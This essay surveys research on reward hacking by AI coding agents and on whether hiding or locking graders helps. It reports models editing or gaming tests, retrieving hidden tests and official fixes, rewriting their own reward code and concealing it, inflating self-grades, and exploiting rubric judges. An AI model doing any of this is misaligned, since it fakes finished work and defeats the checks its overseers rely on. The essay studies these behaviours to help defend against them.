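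Goal preservation therefore protects a grader only if the model's learned objective is the task itself, and a developer can't confirm that by reading the grader's code. The results for o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can move a model towards pleasing its grader, and some language models edit tests they can change. A developer who lets such a model read its tests can't be sure it will behave like the realistic agent, and still needs to control what the model can modify.

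## Experiments with visible, read-only and hidden graders

Researchers can test how much concealment helps with today's coding agents by varying the agents' access to their test files. The most direct experiment of this kind is in *ImpossibleBench*, where Zhong and colleagues compared agents that could edit their tests, agents that could only read them, and agents that could not see them.

### Tests that contradict the task

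A passing score doesn't normally show whether an agent solved the task or cheated. Zhong and colleagues got around this by altering the tests of existing tasks in one of two ways, so that no correct solution could pass. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected answer. In the leap-year example, the test for 2024 would now expect "no". A "conflicting" change adds a second test that contradicts the original, so 2024 would have to be both a leap year and not a leap year. An agent's cheating rate is the share of these impossible tasks that it passes, and the ideal rate is 0%.

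The tasks were 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test against the project's official fix and against the unrepaired code, and discarded the test if either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not check its altered tests this way.

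Zhong and colleagues tested eight models, all released in 2025, and instructed each one to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Even so, they report headline cheating rates of 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. GPT-5's figure is for the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

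Some of this cheating is relatively mild. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for reward hacking in programming, points out that many of the violations correct a wrong test. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 restored an altered check so that it required the right behaviour again. The model disobeyed the instruction to leave the tests alone, but a user would probably mind this less than code written to satisfy a wrong test.

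The altered tests also have unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark to study how training affects models, left out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. Some of these files did not compile. An agent can't pass such a file by special-casing its answers, though it might by repairing the file. These faults affect 16–19% of the SWE-bench tasks, so the exact cheating rates and the comparisons between editable and read-only tests are less certain than they look.

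### Three levels of access

In the main experiments, agents could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues then ran two restricted versions of the SWE-bench experiment. In the read-only version, the scorer undid any changes to the tests before running them, which protected their integrity. In the hidden version, the agents could not see the tests, which protected their confidentiality as well.

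| Agent's access to the tests | Passes on impossible tasks | Score on the ordinary benchmark | Ways to cheat that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | High | Editing the tests, or writing code that games them |
| Read only | Fewer, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | High again | Writing code that games the tests |
| Hidden | Almost none | Lower | Guessing what the tests require |

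The read-only restriction helped most with models that usually cheated by editing the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this method accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, and editing tests, rigging comparisons, recording earlier calls so that the same input could return different outputs, and special-casing each accounted for more than 14% of their cheating. Only editing tests requires write access to them, so a developer needs to know how a particular model tends to cheat to predict how much a read-only restriction will help.

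Agents did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks when the tests were hidden, as might be expected, since a test often contains details that the written request leaves out. SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so the lower scores came from the benchmark's usual setup, and the visible tests had been giving agents extra help.

Some of that help may have been with cheating. Zhong and colleagues read some of the runs on ordinary tasks that an automated reviewer had flagged, and found that most of them involved cheating, including edited tests and special-casing. The drop in scores therefore probably combines a loss of useful information with a loss of undeserved passes, but the experiment doesn't show how large each part is. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only, where feasible.

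A few agents passed impossible tests that they couldn't see. According to a footnote in the paper, most of them seem to have written more general code to cope with unexpected tests. These passes are poor evidence of cheating, because an agent can satisfy a false test it has never seen by accident or by writing unusually accommodating code. The rule that every pass is a violation is therefore less reliable when the tests are hidden.

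### Opportunity and disposition

Concealment made successful cheating rare, but the agents may have been just as willing to cheat as before. The rate of successful cheating is the product of two quantities:

P(successful cheating) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose one agent tries to cheat on 80% of tasks and another on 5%. If 90% of attempts succeed when the tests are visible, the agents successfully cheat on 72% and 4.5% of tasks. If only 1% succeed when the tests are hidden, those rates fall to 0.8% and 0.05%. Both agents then look trustworthy, even though they try to cheat as often as before.

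In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests was almost bound to bring the cheating rate near zero, because an agent that can't see an altered test has no reason to give the wrong answer it requires. The result shows that the agents lost the opportunity to cheat, but it is almost no evidence of how likely they are to cheat when they can. Removing the opportunity may be enough for developers, but they can't conclude that the same agent is safe with a grader it can see, or that it won't go looking for the hidden one.

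To study an agent's disposition to hack, researchers have to count failed attempts too. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding model from Microsoft Research, calls a hacking behaviour "present" if the record shows that the agent did it, and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score. For example, if an agent weakens a test but the grader later overwrites that file, the behaviour is present but not effective.

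FrogNano worked on SWE-bench tasks with hidden tests, an unrestricted command line and internet access. Kim and colleagues report hacking attempts in 3.07% of its runs. Many involved altering tests or searching the project's history for later changes, which could contain the official fix. They state in an appendix that none of the attempts succeeded, but the same appendix describes one example as a confirmed effective hack and implies 31 confirmed cases among 2,499 runs (1.2%). The numbers are therefore rough, but they show that a model may still attempt to hack when its tests are hidden and the grader is protected.

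Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, describes other agents that obtained a benchmark's hidden tests or official fixes from the internet or from a project's stored history. One used the tests it found for special-casing. The vendor selected these examples, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. But like the agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer, these agents had a hidden grader and tried to get around the restriction.

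### Changing the instructions instead

Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions while leaving the tests visible. They used the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks and four prompts, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the next dropped the request to pass them. A third said that a correct implementation mattered more than passing flawed tests, and the strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a flaw.

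Changing the prompt's wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, about as low as one could expect from hiding the tests. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the ordinary tasks, so GPT-5 avoided the kind of loss that came with hiding the tests on SWE-bench. In this experiment the models saw the tests in their prompts but had no tools for editing files, so the improvement came from less gaming, not less tampering.

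The loosest prompt explains some of the cheating, because a model can't follow its instruction to pass all the tests without breaking the specification. But GPT-5 and o3 both still cheated more than 85% of the time when that instruction was removed. A clear instruction about what to do with a bad test seems to have mattered more than removing it.

The benefit of stricter prompts varied a lot between models and tasks. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated on 33% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%, compared with a looser prompt. A developer who relied on the LiveCodeBench result for GPT-5 would have badly overestimated how much the same kind of instruction could reduce cheating in a large software project.

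Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person worked better there. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still read and edit the tests as before, so much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models seems to have depended on having no acceptable way to stop. Allowing several submissions with feedback had the opposite effect, raising average cheating on the conflicting tasks across all the models from 33% to 38%. It also raised the average score on ordinary SWE-bench from 80% to 83%.

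A developer can learn more about a model's disposition from these results than from the hidden-test result, because the opportunity to cheat stayed the same while the behaviour changed. The results also complicate the claim in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) that *ImpossibleBench* measures whether models can cheat in this way, not whether they are inclined to. GPT-5 was no less capable under the strict prompt, so its 1% cheating rate must mostly reflect its inclination under those instructions.

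### The same access after different training

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), gave models the same opportunity to tamper but varied their training. Researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded it for agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. They then placed the model in an environment they had never trained it in, where it had access to a copy of its own training code, including the code that computed its reward.

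The model, which had previously been rewarded for cheating, changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700. In seven of these it also tried to cover up the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful could also see and edit the code, but it made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

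Training the model not to be sycophantic substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and adding the usual harmlessness training made no significant difference. Anthropic stressed that the set-up was artificial, since the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private space in which to plan. They made no claim about how often the models of 2024 would tamper in realistic settings. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that a model could learn to tamper without being directly trained to do it.

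Thaman more recently compared two models that share an architecture and early training. DeepSeek-V3 learned its later skills mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned them through reinforcement learning. On the same tasks, with the same files available, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). Access can't explain this gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the models' later training differed in other ways too.

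Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a simpler form of write access, in which a model chooses its own score. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. Each model trained under three conditions:

- In the Control condition, an outside measure of the answer's quality determined the reward.
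- In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored that grade.
- In the Selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

The last two conditions used the same request for a grade and differed only in whether the grade counted. The theory predicts that if a false grade always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r, where r is less than 1, then choosing the false grade is better by at least 1 − r, whatever weight later rewards carry. For example, if the best honest answer earned 0.2, the advantage would be 0.8.

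For Llama's summaries in the Selfgrade condition, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-assigned grade minus the average measured quality. For summaries, inflation peaked at about 0.92 when the grade counted toward the reward and was about 0.55 when the grade didn't, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

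The remaining 0.55 may not all be overconfidence, because the researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary can use different words and score badly. The difference between the last two conditions is therefore better evidence than either figure alone. The models were also small, and giving itself a high grade is about the easiest way for a model to tamper. Still, taking away the model's control of its reward removed much of the inflation without hiding anything about how the grading worked.

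### Restricting access when the task is possible

Results from impossible tasks may not carry over to the tasks agents usually face, which they can complete honestly. Thaman's benchmark tested thirteen models on tasks of this usual kind, multi-step jobs such as processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing missing records. The final grader always ran outside the agents' workspace and checked their results against hidden data. But in the standard version, the workspace also held scoring scripts and other files that agents didn't need, which Thaman says is common in public benchmarks.

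A hardened version gave agents access to fewer files, protected those used for scoring, checked each step and randomised some intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Tested separately, stricter boundaries around the grader reduced exploits by 41.5%, and reduced file access cut them by 36.9%. Concealment therefore helped, but it worked best when combined with protections that didn't rely on hiding information.

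The hardened version avoided the loss of performance that Zhong and colleagues found when they hid tests, probably because Thaman mostly removed files that honest work didn't require. In one log-searching task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman removed the file, the same model did the search properly. A SWE-bench test can also be a shortcut, but it helps explain what the user wants. Hiding information does little harm to performance unless the information also clarifies the task.

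One of Thaman's results suggests that hidden checks might encourage shortcuts. On chains of up to seven connected steps, exploit rates rose sharply at a length of five. The fifth step was the first that agents couldn't check, because the grader judged it by criteria they couldn't access. Thaman interprets this as a sign that shortcuts become more attractive when agents have to submit work they can't verify. But the added length could also explain the rise, and each model attempted only five chains of each length. The experiment didn't vary the visibility of the fifth check on its own, so Thaman's interpretation still needs testing and is not yet a strong argument against hidden tests.

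Exploits also became more common when honest work took more effort. Thaman made the tasks harder but left the available exploits unchanged. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard versions. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be significant by itself. A developer who finds no exploits on easy tasks can't assume there will be none on difficult ones.

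Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two findings are compatible. Honest work on an impossible task fails regardless of difficulty, but extra difficulty can make cheating harder because the agent must understand more of the software first. On a possible task, extra difficulty makes honest work harder while the exploit stays just as easy.

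### Shortcuts left in plain sight

Some researchers now plant opportunities to cheat and record which models take them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave each model a simulated file system containing ordinary files, a planted shortcut and a mechanism that recorded whether the model used it. Twelve models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played 21 games in runs of three. The table gives the share of runs in which a model used the shortcut at least once.

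| Planted opportunity | Average over 12 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file that contains the solution | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Exploiting a bug in the game's readable source code | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Editing what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

The bug in the source code is the closest parallel to a readable but flawed grader, and the models were most prone to exploit it. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs, so avoiding one kind of shortcut did not guarantee avoiding another. Models read their opponents' instructions much more often than they interfered with them. GLM-5.1, for instance, read them in 60% of runs and interfered with them in 5.7%. This gives some support to treating read access and write access as separate risks, though an opponent's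 instructions are not a reward function.

This design can count an attempt even if the model loses the game. It can also overcount, because it treats any reading of a planted file as a hack, and a model might open a file out of curiosity. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same method to more realistic command-line tasks, with a planted solution and a planted set of held-out tests. It records every access to those files but can't detect hacks that the researchers didn't plant, so its rates are a lower bound.

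Secrecy may also become less effective over a long run. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of *Wordle* in a row with memory of the earlier games. Models often needed several games to find the solution file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Hiding a file that an agent can eventually find therefore delays cheating, and the delay helps less the longer the agent works. In a related experiment with five models, explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not stop them.

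Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, locked the grader and put the shortcut in the data. Their agents had to build models that predict a number or a label from a table. They could improve their score on a public test set, using an evaluator that they could run but not edit. A second, held-out test set was invisible to them. In one task, each row came from a source such as a particular user or device, and its value was

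y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where x is the row's measurements, β gives their true weights, and b is an offset specific to the source. An honest model can learn β. But the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could also look up each source's offset and get a much better public score. The held-out set contained only new sources, for which the lookup was useless.

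Across seven agents and three tasks, automated judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because many of its runs recorded no experiments. Write protection couldn't prevent this kind of gaming because the agents didn't need to modify the evaluator.

In half of the runs, the prompt told the agents to optimise the public score and did not mention validity, so it is debatable whether an agent that exploited a pattern in the data was cheating or doing as it was told. The other half are stronger evidence because their prompt explicitly warned against leakage and similar shortcuts. The average hacking rate in those runs was 54.0%, only 6.2 percentage points lower than without the warning. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Prasad and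 colleagues also found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in most of the runs that both judges had classified as hacking, so ignorance doesn't explain much of this behaviour.

The held-out test set exposed the agents' hacking but did not deter it. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the median increase in error between the public and held-out sets was 1.005 for runs that the judges classified as hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges saw the held-out scores, so this gap isn't independent proof that their classifications were right, but it shows that the apparent gains disappeared on new data. Held-out tests can still miss gaming when they resemble the visible tests too closely or cover too little. *EvilGenie* found incorrect programs that passed every visible and held-out test.

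## Hiding part of the objective

Developers can show an agent only part of its objective. They can state the aim, and even publish the grading method, while keeping the exact checks secret or choosing them at random. Schools do this when they publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to prepare for all of a subject if they couldn't know which part the test would cover.

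### Held-out tests

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, hiding the tests almost ended successful cheating, but those tests were wrong on purpose. When hidden tests are correct, a faulty solution can still pass them by luck. Suppose a solution gives the wrong answer in a share p of all cases, and the grader draws n cases at random after the agent has submitted its work. The solution passes every test with probability

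(1 − p)ⁿ.

A solution that fails 10% of cases has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten random tests and about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing thirty.

Random tests usually catch common errors but often miss rare ones. In the leap-year task, suppose the grader tests twenty random years between 1 and 9999. The special-cased function, which returns "yes" only for 2000 and 2024, is wrong for 24% of the years in that range, so it has a 0.4% chance of passing. The function with the honest mistake, which uses 1000 instead of 400 in the rule for century years, is wrong for only 25 of the 9,999 years, so it passes 95% of the time. The grader would need to test about 1,200 random years to have a 95% chance of catching it.

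A reviewer who knows where mistakes are likely can do much better. If the grader draws ten of its twenty years from the 99 century years, the second function passes only about 5% of the time. The developer can announce this rule in advance, because it tells the agent only that it needs to get century years right.

No number of tests will help if the developer draws them all from cases where the mistake has no effect. The only century year between 1901 and 2099 is 2000, which is divisible by both 400 and 1000. A grader that drew only from those years would never catch a leap-year program that checks for divisibility by 1000 instead of 400.

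### How feedback wears away a secret

The 35% figure applies to a single submission by an agent that has learned nothing about the tests. Suppose an agent submits five solutions to the same ten hidden tests. Each solution is wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that at least one solution passes all ten tests is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. With thirty tests, the agent needs sixteen submissions for an even chance that at least one passes. An agent that uses each score to choose its next submission, as in the earlier example with three unknown weights, can do better.

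With fixed tests, a faulty solution that passes once will pass every time, and a training algorithm will reinforce it as if it were correct. If the grader draws ten new cases for each submission, the same solution passes only 35% of the time, while a correct one always passes and so earns almost three times as much reward on average. Drawing new cases requires a large supply with known answers. These are easy to produce for leap years but hard to produce for repairs to real software. A developer with a limited supply can instead limit how many scores the agent receives and keep some tests for a single final evaluation.

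People can also gradually uncover a secret by pooling what they know. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system with a secret formula. A crowdsourcing project collected data from the public to reconstruct it. Many copies of an AI agent could combine their scores in the same way, even if each copy received only a few.

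### Uncertain rewards

A developer can also keep an agent unsure how much each part of a job counts, since an agent that knows the weights may game them. For example, the magazine *U.S. News* ranked law schools by a published formula. Ederer and colleagues report that some schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise their median test scores, and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

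A worker has ten units of effort to divide between tasks A and B. The employer scores one task and pays 1 for each unit of effort spent on it. The worker values an amount of pay w at √w, so each extra unit of money is worth less than the last. If the worker knows that the employer will score A, the worker puts all ten units into A and none into B. Now suppose the employer chooses which task to score by tossing a fair coin after the work is finished.

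| Effort on A and B | Possible pay | Expected pay | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 or 0 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 8 and 2 | 8 or 2 | 5 | 2.12 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 either way | 5 | 2.24 |

A worker who dislikes risk does best under the coin toss by splitting the effort evenly, because this guarantees a payment of 5. A risk-neutral worker, who cares only about expected pay, would be indifferent between all the splits and so would have no reason to balance the work.

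Even this indifference depends on the tasks being equally hard. Suppose the employer pays for output, and a unit of output on B takes two units of effort. A risk-neutral worker would then do only A. The worker with square-root utility would spend two-thirds of the effort on A and one-third on B, and receive either 6.67 or 1.67, which averages 4.17. This worker would be just as happy with a guaranteed 3.75. The difference of 0.42 is the cost of the risk, and an employer who has to compete for workers must compensate them for it.

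In the model that Ederer and colleagues study, only the worker knows which task is easier, and pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. They prove that no choice of published pay schemes of this kind can get both types of worker, those who find A easier and those who find B easier, to do some of each task. A random scheme can. In its simplest form, the employer pays for only one task, chosen by a coin toss. If the worker still does some of both, the difference in effort between them is

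ln λ / (rβ),

where λ is how many times more costly effort is on the harder task, r is the worker's risk aversion and β is the rate of pay. Doubling the worker's risk aversion halves the difference. If risk aversion is too low, the worker drops the harder task altogether.

The random scheme works best when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker is strongly risk-averse but only slightly prefers one task. It also works better if performance measurements have little random error, or similar errors for both tasks. A published scheme is better when the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, because the employer can pay more for the other one. It is also better when the worker isn't risk-averse enough to balance the tasks, or when balancing them costs the employer more than it is worth.

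These results apply only to simple pay schemes. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published contract could create the same incentives more cheaply. In the first example, an 8–2 split gives the worker an even chance of 8 or 2, which costs the employer 5 on average. A contract that openly promised 4.5 for that split would be worth just as much to the worker. The random scheme is still easier to explain, and it can save money because the employer needs to measure only the chosen task.

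This is a weak argument for hiding the weights from an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected reward, so the agent is more like the risk-neutral worker. A developer could build the square root into the reward function, but then scoring both tasks openly would produce the same balance. Held-out tests work even on a risk-neutral agent, because a function written for four particular years scores worse on average than a general solution when the grader checks other years.

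### When secrecy hurts the party that keeps the secret

Ghalme and colleagues study a bank that decides which loan applicants to approve. Applicants can make themselves look better without becoming more likely to repay, for example by holding several credit cards. The bank expects this and sets a stricter rule to compensate. Keeping the rule secret can cause the bank to make more mistakes, even though it seems like an extra precaution.

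Suppose applicants are creditworthy if their true score is at least 50, and that anyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points. The bank therefore requires 60. If it publishes this requirement, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach 60 and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If it keeps the requirement secret and applicants guess that it is 55, those between 50 and 55 raise their scores only to 55, and those between 55 and 60 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank rejects both groups, although all are creditworthy. If applicants guess 65, those between 50 and 55 think the requirement is out of reach and don't try, so the bank wrongly rejects them.

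Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public. They prove that this price is positive whenever secrecy changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the public rule's error rate. This is because secrecy can correct only the mistakes the bank would make with a public rule, and every other changed outcome is a new mistake. If the public rule is wrong about 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%, at most 5% go from wrong to right and at least 7% go from right to wrong. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), they were the first to show that the price can be positive in this setting.

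They also simulated the problem with 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. Each simulated applicant learned the secret rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With samples of 4,096, it still added about 4 points, so even a fairly good guess at the rule didn't remove the harm. Applicants with few social connections did worse because they had fewer results to learn from.

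The experiment used the platform's own risk scores as the correct answers, not records of who repaid. The price of opacity can also be negative, because applicants' wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the bank's mistakes. The loss arises because the bank keeps its rule secret but designs it as if applicants knew it. A bank that could predict applicants' guesses could allow for them, but secrecy makes those guesses harder to predict.

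It is safer to disclose every requirement and hide only the particular cases used to check it. An honest programmer doesn't need to know which twenty years a grader will draw. But a developer who doesn't say what form the answer should take will reject good work because its author guessed wrong, just as a bank that hides its requirement can reject creditworthy applicants.

### Learning a rubric's weaknesses without reading it

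For tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer, developers often train language models with rubrics, or weighted lists of criteria. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. As with other hidden graders, the trained model can learn the judge's weaknesses without seeing the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical and science questions. The model saw only the questions, not the criteria GPT-4o-mini used to judge its answers. At regular intervals, the researchers picked out the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit and had three stronger models judge the same answers on them. The share of these new credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39%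 to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

The judge often credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something they should have stated, or were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The mix of errors barely changed during training, so the model seems to have exploited the same few weaknesses more and more often. Using a stronger judge helped a great deal where hiding the rubric had not been enough, with the share of rejected credits staying at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

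A stronger judge can't fix a bad rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge for training, evaluators with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but evaluators without it preferred the original model's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this kind of failure to scoring answers by adding up points. An answer that leaves out an urgent referral can make up the lost points with easy advice about rest and fluids.

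In that paper's medical experiment, training raised a model's score for covering the rubric's criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and held out from training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Without the held-out criteria, the training would have looked like a success. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers then grouped the same training criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them, which recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, which also lets certain failures cancel a group's points, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. Another model, not a clinician, applied the physicians' criteria.

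A model that can read the rubric can find its faults without a long training run. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model rubrics that other models had written for questions with no supportable answer. One question called for an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence supplied didn't support any figure. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

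Across 150 such tasks, the attacker exploited 8–26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. These rates are uncertain because they depend on how a model checks the answers for dishonesty. On a harder set of 45 tasks, changing only that check moved the rate for one set of rubrics from 33% to as high as 76%. On those tasks, the attacker exploited none of the rubrics based on a careful list of what the evidence did and didn't support. The attacker could read those rubrics just as easily, so the quality of the rubric mattered more than whether the attacker could read it.

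### Changing the rubric during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out some of its criteria during training. At each step, the grader randomly drops a set fraction of the criteria for a question, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 of the model's answers to that question on the same criteria, so the comparison between them is fair. Evaluation still uses the full rubric.

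The researchers scored the model every 20 steps on questions from outside its training data, using two judges. GPT-4o-mini, the "proxy" judge, also supplied the training rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the "gold" judge, was stronger but cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for evaluation. Without dropout, both scores on the medical questions rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. This suggests that the model was learning to tailor its answers to the proxy judge, because if that judge had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

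The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training, from steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that the proxy judge credited but the gold judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical gold score | Medical overclaimed | Science gold score | Science overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
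| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the medical gold score to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the gold score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout, but a developer needs the expensive judge to find that peak.

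It isn't obvious why dropout should work, since random weights don't change what a risk-neutral agent prefers. Suppose one answer beats the average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the grader drops each criterion half the time, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a variance of 4, while the second's has a variance of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they present this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

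Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and the grader drops each with probability one half, it drops all three only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them usually still earns some reward. The researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes all three half the time. In their main comparisons, this raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

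Most of these figures come from a single training run per setting, and results varied in the one setting the researchers repeated. With half the criteria dropped, a 4-billion-parameter model's gold score on medical questions was 26.2% in the main results but 23.1% in a second run. The score without dropout was 23.2%, so the second run showed no gain. The larger model's improvements of 6.4 and 7.0 points in science exceed this difference between runs, but the researchers haven't repeated those runs.

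## What overseers gain from a readable objective

An overseer who can read a grader can find faults that don't show up in its scores. For example, a grader for leap-year code might test only years for which a wrong century rule still gives the right answer.

### What the arguments for transparency support

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from an AI safety research institute, makes a general version of this argument. Testing a system from the outside gives people some confidence that it will behave as intended. If they can also read how it works, they can use methods such as formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. These methods can find rare faults that ordinary tests miss. Formal verification is best known in chip design, especially since a division error in a processor cost Intel $500 million.

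MIRI's post also cautions that a proof is only as good as the specification, so it offers no protection in situations the designers didn't foresee. It adds that size may matter, because people can read 200 rules much more easily than 100,000. Reviewers can all have access to a grader with thousands of machine-written tests and still not understand it. The post suggested extra investment in transparent kinds of AI, but today's most capable systems are neural networks, which the post described as among the least transparent. An overseer can therefore usually read a language model's grader more easily than the model itself.

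*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) gives the example of a bank that uses a machine-learning system to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The bank deliberately keeps applicants' race from the system, but the approval rate for black applicants falls anyway. The bank may never learn why if the system is a complicated neural network. With a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions that a person can follow, an auditor may discover that the system penalises people who were born or once lived in poor areas.

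"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence," by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that AI systems that do socially important work should be transparent to inspection and robust against manipulation. A scanner that searches luggage for bombs, for example, must still work when someone has looked for a shape that confuses it. The paper lists both auditability and incorruptibility as requirements but doesn't discuss how they might conflict. A public description of the scanner could help a smuggler find a shape that confuses it. Letting only inspectors read the design would avoid much of this problem.

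For more general systems, nobody can check behaviour in every situation in advance, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that people must verify "what the system is trying to do". The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, because it played better than they did. But they could be confident that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions, because they had written it to search for those positions. Deep Blue is the best case for a readable objective, because it pursues the goal in its code.

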